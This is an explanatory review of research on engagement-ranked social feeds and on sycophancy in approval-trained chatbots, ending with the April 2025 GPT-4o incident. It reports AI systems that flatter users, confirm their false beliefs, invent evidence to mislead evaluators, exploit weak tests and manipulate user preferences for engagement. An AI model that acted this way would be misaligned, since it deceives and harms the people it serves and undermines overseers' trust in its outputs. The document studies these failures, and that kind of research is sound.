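Facebook and Instagram show a different pattern. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so the normal ranking had been showing them less of it. But on Facebook they saw less uncivil content.

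Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that political posts made up 50.2% of X's ranked feed and 46.5% of its chronological feed in 2023. The ranked feed also had 58% fewer posts from news organisations. The content that engagement ranking amplifies therefore depends on the platform, and amplification of anger is the most consistent finding only on the Twitter-like networks that these researchers studied.

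### Whether feeds change attitudes

A feed can show angrier posts without changing what its readers think. Participants in the Twitter audit felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading the ranked tweets, but they were answering questions about each tweet as they read, and the researchers did not check whether the feeling lasted.

Guess and colleagues followed people for up to three months and found that the chronological feed substantially reduced the time they spent on the platforms but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. The result may not apply to Facebook's normal ranking. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group's ranked feed was therefore less misleading than usual for part of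 the study.

#### Switching a ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the null result may also arise because people have already absorbed most of a ranking's influence before researchers switch it off. Their experiment on X tested the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so being assigned the ranked feed meant switching to it.

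Switching the ranking on moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% CI 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off had an estimated effect of only 0.02 standard deviations. The published statistics rule out a reversal even half as large as the effect of switching it on.

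The likely mechanism is that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom some of them then followed. A person who follows an activist keeps seeing that activist's posts in a chronological feed. But the researchers could not rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from other users.

This is good evidence that a ranking system can change political views, but weaker evidence about engagement feedback, because the experiment compared complete feeds. X's ranking may favour conservative posts because people respond to them, or because of other choices by the company. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. But an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

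#### Changing only the hostile posts

Neither direction of the switch changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Experiments that target hostile posts have slightly changed people's feelings about opponents.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to flag political posts on X in real time if they had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. A browser extension then moved flagged posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added flagged posts to others' feeds, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

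After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% CI 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees more coldly (95% CI 0.2 to 4.8). Exposure fell by 91% in the first group and rose by only 23% in the second, so it is surprising that the effects were similar in size. The confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the similarity.

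Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people assigned to one of five alternative rankings. Some moved constructive posts up, one also moved toxic posts down, and others added or replaced posts, for instance with news from reliable sources. Across 9,386 participants, including a control group, the alternatives taken together reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The alternative rankings had no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

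These results can all be right. Replacing a whole ranking changes many kinds of content at once, and the effects may cancel out, as when Facebook users saw less incivility but more untrustworthy news. The extensions changed only particular kinds of post. A language model chose which posts to move, without using anyone's clicks, so these experiments show that a feed's contents can affect people, but not how much of that effect comes from engagement ranking.

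Over eight weeks, engagement ranking in the Bluesky experiment made people think that their network was more hostile to the other party, but it did not significantly change what they themselves posted, liked or shared.

#### The price of a calmer feed

If hostile posts increase engagement, a company that removes them should lose some engagement. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore amplify hostility partly because it amplifies political posts.

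The measured losses in engagement are small and inconsistent. The first version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper reported no significant change in time spent or likes. The paper appeared in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences.

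#### What these experiments leave out

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's the same, so they miss any effect of ranking on the people who write the posts. Someone whose furious post reaches ten times as many readers as a calm one has a reason to write another furious post. A ranking system can therefore give outcome feedback to millions of human authors, even though it writes nothing itself. If authors respond to that feedback, even the chronological feeds in these studies contained angrier posts than they would have on a platform without engagement ranking, and the studies underestimate its total effect.

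### Whether a feed learns to change its users

A ranking system can change people by accident. It may show a user angry posts because she replies to them, and she may become angrier as a result, even if the system has learned nothing about that effect. The stronger claim is that a system learns to choose posts because they change users in ways that make them easier to engage later. In theory, an objective that includes later engagement would reward this.

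*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed in a simulation that a recommender can shift its users' preferences. The simulated users were equations, not people or language models. The simulation represented each item and each user's preferences as a direction, like a compass bearing, and a user got more value from an item the closer its direction was to their own. At each step, the recommender offered a selection of items, the user picked one, and the user's preferences then shifted towards ones that the available items seemed likely to satisfy.

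All the users started near the same bearing. The researchers made users more predictable around two other bearings, where a recommender could get more engagement from them. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement from only the next choice, and used reinforcement learning to train another to maximise engagement over the long run.

To see whether higher engagement meant that users were better off, Carroll and colleagues valued the same choices in two other ways. They used the preferences people started with, and then the preferences people would have developed if the recommender had offered items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

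| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting almost all users' preferences to the same small range. What users ended up choosing had no value by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

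A penalty for shifting preferences largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight. The penalised system got less engagement than even the short-sighted one, so a company that earns its money from engagement would have a strong reason not to use the penalty.

The simulation can't show whether real feeds do this. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive, and acknowledge that real settings may differ. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and the simulated users had no such beliefs.

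Carroll and colleagues also propose a way for companies to check how a new recommender would change people. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict the recommender's effects. The model correctly rated the penalised system as better, but it underestimated the damage from the long-run recommender. That recommender's results were worth −0.08 by users' starting preferences, but the model predicted 1.28. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which is much harder to get right for real people.

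The closest field evidence is that X's ranking led people to follow new accounts and made them more engaged. But a ranking that predicts only the next click could have the same effect, since showing people an activist's posts gives them the chance to follow that activist. A direct test would randomly assign users to two rankings trained on the same records, one to maximise the next response and the other to maximise engagement over months. Researchers would then give both groups the same feed and check whether users from the long-run group had become easier to engage than the others. None of the field experiments described here made that comparison.

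### From choosing posts to writing them

The gap between what people respond to and what they say they want should also affect AI systems that write. A companion chatbot trained on replies could learn to make provocative remarks because users answer them, even when those users would rather not have read them. A developer who looked only at overall satisfaction could miss this, just as the overall ratings in the Twitter audit hid users' dislike of the ranked political tweets.

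Findings about the power of selection apply less well to chatbots. Posts by thousands of people differ far more than twelve drafts by one chatbot, so a feed can become much angrier through selection alone. On the other hand, a chatbot can write an angry post about night shifts for a single nurse, while a feed can promote one only if somebody has already written it.

The size of the effects in feed studies can't be applied to chatbots either. A week of altered posts changed feelings towards opponents by about two degrees, while conversations in the 2025 UK experiments often moved opinions by about nine points in nine minutes. But those chatbots argued for one position on one issue, whereas a feed mixes jokes, news and arguments from every side. A feed also shows people what others appear to think, which a single chatbot can't do in the same way unless someone uses it to run many accounts.

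Chatbots are also harder to study than ranked feeds. Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one because both contain the same posts, but a chatbot's answer has no unranked version to compare it with, and usually only one user sees it.

The two kinds of system can also work together. If the car-charge group's chatbot writes a hundred posts without any feedback and publishes them all on X, the platform's ranking will show some of them to far more people than others. The ranking therefore selects among the posts by their results, even though the group measures nothing itself. But it selects for engagement, so the posts that spread furthest may be ones that infuriate opponents of the charge and win no new supporters.

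## Preference data and user ratings in studies of sycophancy

Feeds learn mainly from what people do, such as clicking and replying. Chatbots have also learned from which answers people say they prefer. These two signals can differ. For example, Twitter users said they wanted less of the political content that the ranking chose for them. But stated preferences carry a risk too, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training can turn a slight preference into a frequent behaviour.

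### How a preference becomes a behaviour

Developers often collect preferences as comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, also called a preference model, then learns to give each answer a score that fits the raters' choices. The usual assumption is:

probability that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If raters instead choose an answer that agrees with the user 56% of the time over an otherwise identical one that doesn't, the model has to score the agreeing answer about 0.24 higher to match that rate. Someone reading through the comparisons would hardly notice this preference, because raters still choose the other answer 44% of the time.

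Training keeps favouring the higher-scoring kind of answer, so it does not reproduce the 56–44 split. Under the drift-penalty formula, a chatbot that agrees in 1% of its answers before training would agree in 10% afterwards if β is 0.1, and in 56% if β is 0.05.

### What predicted raters' choices

A preference of 56% is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train its Claude 2 preference model. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or empathetic, and used the results to predict which answer the rater chose. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data.

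No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. So when two answers were alike in other respects, including truthfulness, raters leaned towards the one that agreed with the user.

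Sharma and colleagues then checked what happens when a model's answers are optimised against the Claude 2 preference model. The results were mixed:

- When the preference model picked the best of up to 32 drafts by an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.
- During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes. Its feedback on users' arguments also depended more on whether they said they liked the argument.

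The researchers suggest that the effects vary because agreement is only one of many things the preference model rewards. They also made a "non-sycophantic" version of the model by starting each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers. This version consistently picked less sycophantic drafts. The original model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from flattering ones, but gave too little weight to the difference.

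#### Correcting a misconception

One test had a preference model compare two answers to a user who stated a common misconception. One answer was well written and agreed with the user, and the other corrected the user. Across 266 misconceptions, the model preferred the agreeing answer 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, although for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. The unexplained corrections may therefore have lost partly because they lacked an explanation, and not only because they disagreed with the user.

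Paid raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. These raters did not necessarily hold the misconception themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes on hard questions therefore seem to come more from failing to spot errors than from wanting flattery. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix these mistakes, because the raters would still not know the answer.

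### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia predict from their analysis that training will increase sycophancy where the reward model scores agreement above correction, and reduce it elsewhere. To find out how common each case is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

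They then had an ordinary chat model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and more truthful where it scored correction higher. A developer who looks only at the overall rate could therefore see an improvement while the chatbot gets worse on a third of the questions.

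Light optimisation can have the opposite effect to heavy optimisation, because heavy optimisation depends on the highest-scoring answers rather than the average. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief half the time. One in ten of its agreeing answers is written well enough to outscore every correction, and the rest score below every correction. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of four drafts, agreement falls from 50% to 23%. With 64 drafts, at least one is almost always a well-written agreeing answer, so agreement rises to 96%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reward model could reduce sycophancy in a small test but increase it in full-scale training.

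#### Who does the rating

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues argue that shared mistakes should be a worse problem when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. A user who believes a myth will ask about it and then mark down the correction, whereas an independent rater may know the myth is false. They therefore conjecture that training on users' own ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' choices, but did not test this. The conjecture fits OpenAI's experience in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up data to the training of GPT-4o.

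One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. If agreeing answers always score 0.24 higher than corrections, a penalty of 0.24 is just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. Endorsement is hard to detect, however, because an answer can support a false belief by what it leaves out. A model could also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

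### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because some sycophancy appears before it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from models that had only been pretrained to finished assistants. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim that a particular answer was right.

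Their method separates how firmly a model holds its answer from how strongly a claim influences it. They measure both on a logarithmic scale:

- lead = log(probability of the model's answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)
- push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, its lead is about 2.1. A push of 1 makes the model less certain but isn't enough to change its answer, while a push of 3 is.

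Post-training made the typical lead between two and twenty times larger. A finished assistant may therefore change its answer less often than the pretrained model it came from, even though the user's claim influences it just as much. This partly explains why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from, since many of them counted only changed answers.

All the pretrained models already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Post-training changed the size of these shifts but mostly kept their order. Some deference therefore comes from learning to predict text, in which a professor's statement is often good evidence, rather than from rewards for pleasing people.

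Giving in during a conversation instead came mainly from post-training. When a model had answered correctly and the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answer. Every post-trained version gave in more often than its pretrained counterpart, even on answers in which the two were equally confident. Models gave in more often still when the user named a wrong alternative, and most post-trained versions then gave up confident answers almost as readily as doubtful ones.

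But this tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in the OLMo 2 family the tendency grew at every stage. This kind of sycophancy therefore doesn't require preference training, though human approval could still have influenced it indirectly, because fine-tuning examples can come from people or from models trained on ratings.

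Yao and colleagues ran their main tests on fairly small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) that answered with a single letter. Models that reason before answering may behave differently.

### When approval depends on being convinced

Training a chatbot on user ratings can teach it to agree with people rather than persuade them. A resident who opposes the car charge would probably give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agreed with her, so training on her ratings would make it worse at campaigning for the charge. Ratings reward persuasion only if the person has to be convinced before approving, as when a rater has to decide whether an answer is correct.

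Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this situation with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on human preferences. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they earned more for correct judgements.

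The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. False approvals in the table are the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in overall approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of earlier arguments | +6.0 pp | 41.0% | 65.1% |
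| Story questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 pp | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 pp | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training, so the extra approval came mostly from persuading people that wrong answers were right. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

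On the story questions, both versions of the model invented evidence. The original sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, and its arguments could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its false evidence more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed.

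The story questions come close to a direct test of whether approval can teach persuasion, but no one rated the programs during training. The researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because that resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The programming result therefore shows that a model can learn to exploit weak checks, and such checks need not involve anyone's approval.

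The increase of 18 to 24 percentage points in false approvals is also much larger than the gains from training on changes in political opinion. But these evaluators had no stake in the answers and little time to check them, and a voter's view of a car charge is harder to change.

#### A dispute about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the story experiment had serious flaws. They examined the code and found that the reward models scored each argument without seeing the story, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story, which was too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. It had little chance of learning to be right, so it could raise its reward mainly by sounding right.

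Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general chat preferences, but replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and gave the full story to both the model being trained and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again shortened the story and hid it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

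The original researchers stand by their claim in a reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies also cut long texts short to save computing power. They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

The critics did not show their retrained model's answers to people, so it is unknown whether its remaining mistakes were more convincing. They also did not retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. However, Wen and colleagues' own control experiment is consistent with the critique. When they rewarded models for being correct, the models improved at the task and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

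The evidence therefore suggests that training a model on approval leads it to mislead mainly when a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a right one, or when the model has no good way of finding the right answer. Many real uses are still at risk. Users can often test a program, but nobody can easily check a chatbot's claim that a user's sister owes her an apology.

### Advice that takes the user's side

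When people ask for advice about personal conflicts, they may reward agreement that harms them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for not evaluating how people perceive the models' answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both what people thought of sycophantic advice and how it affected them.

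In an initial comparison, 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average than people did. The 49% figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since people affirmed the action in 39% of general requests for advice and the models' rate was 48 points higher.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from cases where the community had decided they were. The models still took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one post by someone who had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

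In three experiments, 2,405 people received a reply that either endorsed their side of a conflict or did not. They then rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the differences between the two groups on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
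| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral style of reply | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own conflict, in an eight-turn chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Part of each difference may be due to the critical replies making people doubt themselves rather than the endorsements making them more certain. The style of the reply and its supposed author had no significant effect on either outcome. The differences depended on whether the reply endorsed the person's actions, so a developer could remove a chatbot's gushing tone without removing the problem.

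Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported that quality ratings were about 9% higher for sycophantic replies, both for imagined conflicts and in the live chat. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would reward advice that left people less willing to apologise.

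The sycophantic model changed people's judgement of themselves in the direction that suited them, so pleasing them and changing their minds overlapped. This doesn't show that the model could persuade anyone of an unwelcome view. A model trained on approval could become very good at strengthening what people already believe, or would like to believe, without becoming better at persuading people who disagree.

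### Ratings of disempowering conversations

Real users' ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, or to let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person did afterwards.

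Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of risk.

This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Users choose which conversations to rate, and they may be more grateful for a conversation about a break-up than for one about a spreadsheet, whatever the chatbot writes. Some people may also really want to hand over a decision. To see what training would reward, the researchers tested a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on prompts they had generated. The model sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, so its scores would not reliably discourage such answers.

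In conversations that risked creating false beliefs, the chatbot most often confirmed what the user already suspected, for example that someone was persecuting them, and seldom made things up. The user then built on the confirmation and asked for more, and in most of these conversations the risk grew as they continued. Repeated agreement may therefore make a person's belief much more extreme, not just stronger, even if the chatbot never argues against them.

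Sharma and colleagues also found evidence of actual harm. In about 50 cases, people sent a partner, relative or romantic interest a message that the chatbot had written or coached them on, and many regretted it. In about 50 others, people adopted false beliefs, and many acted on them, for instance by ending relationships.

Asking for ratings a week later might identify the messages that people regret sending. It would help less with false beliefs, because most people who adopted them showed no regret and might still give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

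## Incident records from deployed chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The incident is probably the best public example of what can happen when a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval. But nobody designed it as an experiment, so it is harder to interpret than laboratory evidence on ratings.

### How the update became sycophantic

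OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a more specific account dated 2 May, it wrote that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One of the changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

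A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.10 lower than a candid one, while users' ratings score it 0.30 higher. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, flattery loses overall:

0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0.30 = −0.06

If they make up 30%, flattery wins:

0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.30 = +0.02

These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights. In the example, each signal scores flattery the same as before, so a developer who checked each one separately would find no change.

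The updated model praised people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

### How the model passed its tests

User feedback entered this case twice. Ratings helped to train the model, and then tests on users helped OpenAI decide which model to release.

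Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on users. Their investigation for *The New York Times* draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and OpenAI chose the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety to try on some of its users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

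HH did worse with Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

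OpenAI's account does not mention daily returns, so the claim that HH won partly on retention comes only from the unnamed employees. The claim is plausible, because Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that OpenAI had been tracking since early 2023 how often people used the chatbot.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both depended on what users liked. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which then passes a test that counts their ratings. The Model Behavior team judged HH by a different standard, which may be why it noticed the problem.

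Many of OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH after its release. They may not have been typical, or flattery may please people in a short test but annoy them after a few days. The published accounts do not show whether people used ChatGPT less while HH was live, so it is unclear whether a longer retention test would have caught the problem.

### Selecting for retention without training on it

Even if no model trains on engagement, choosing which one to release by how many users return can favour flattery, and the effect can build up over several releases. Suppose a company tests five candidate models that differ in how much they flatter people, purely by accident. Across the candidates, flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with how often users return. The best of five random draws lies about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so if the company releases the candidate with the highest return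 rate, the expected increase in flattery is:

1.16 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations

If the company builds each new set of five candidates from the previous winner, and each set varies as much as the first, four releases would increase flattery by about 2.3 standard deviations.

Companies could instead choose models by how much they help people, but helpfulness is hard to measure, while return visits are easy to count and more closely tied to revenue. According to the argument that A/B testing selects for retention, companies will therefore tend to keep updates that increase return visits, including those that do so by making people dependent or by hiding the chatbot's mistakes.

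One good objection to this argument is that choosing one of five models provides at most 2.3 bits of information, far less than training on millions of ratings, and works only if the candidates already differ. Another is that people also return to a chatbot because it is accurate or fast, so selection for retention may mostly favour better models. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) likewise describes return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Chai's trial, in which reply-ranking models increased retention, did not measure whether the people who stayed were better off.

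However, user numbers can also influence which training methods engineers choose, which could matter far more than choosing among finished models. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe how OpenAI came to rely on user feedback in training GPT-4o. The feedback came largely from users comparing pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on this feedback did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but the training increased daily users, a rise that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. According to the report, this success led engineers to keep using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

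If that report is right, developers chose a method of training on approval partly because of measured engagement. Each such decision contains little information, but the resulting method can reward flattery in millions of comparisons.

### What the incident cannot isolate

The sudden change after the release is good evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs ratings. To isolate that effect, OpenAI would have to train the same update again without the ratings, and it has not published such a test. It has written only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked.

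The new reward based on thumbs ratings can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March, before the update that added this reward. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep recent gains in maths, science and coding. GG's flattery could have come from the side-by-side comparisons, earlier use of thumbs ratings, or something unrelated to user feedback.

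Harm is even harder to attribute to a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In one case, the chatbot told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. Conversations like this show what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened to the person without it.

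The cases also have no comparison group. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 100,000 of them had a crisis in a given week for unrelated reasons, that would be 5,000 people, some of whom would probably have been talking to ChatGPT at the time. But reporters can find only a fraction of the cases, so 50 is not an estimate of the total. HH was available for only a few days, while the reported harms continued through the spring and summer, so most of them probably involved other versions.

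Better evidence may come from investigations. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy, user retention and advertising, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records might show how much weight the company gave to each signal. Eight states sued OpenAI that October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), but no court has yet tested their allegations.

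### Why a larger A/B test would not be enough

A test that measures engagement well can still miss serious harm, because the harm may affect very few people. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

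Suppose OpenAI runs a test comparing two models on 100,000 users each. If about half the users return on a given day, the test can detect a difference of roughly half a percentage point in the return rate. But only about 70 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania. A model that increased this number by a fifth would add 14 people, and chance typically produces a difference of about 12. The test would probably miss the increase, although across all of ChatGPT's users it would amount to more than 100,000 additional people.

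OpenAI could look for these users specifically, or test the model on conversations like theirs before anyone uses it. After the rollback it promised several changes of this second kind:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour or personality could block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
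- Some updates would go first to volunteers who had agreed to give direct feedback.

The second change addresses the decision to approve HH. The new sycophancy tests help only if they cover the situations in which a model flatters people. Public sycophancy tests failed to detect the chatbots that Williams and colleagues had trained to target a few gameable users.

OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could penalise advice that people come to regret. But if the employees' account is right, HH did well on daily returns, a measure that already covers a longer period than a rating of one answer. Measuring over an even longer period will not prevent the problem if the company measures only whether people come back.

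### From safer models to a growth target

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt as if they had lost a friend.

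In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI. According to four employees with access to the company's internal messages, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

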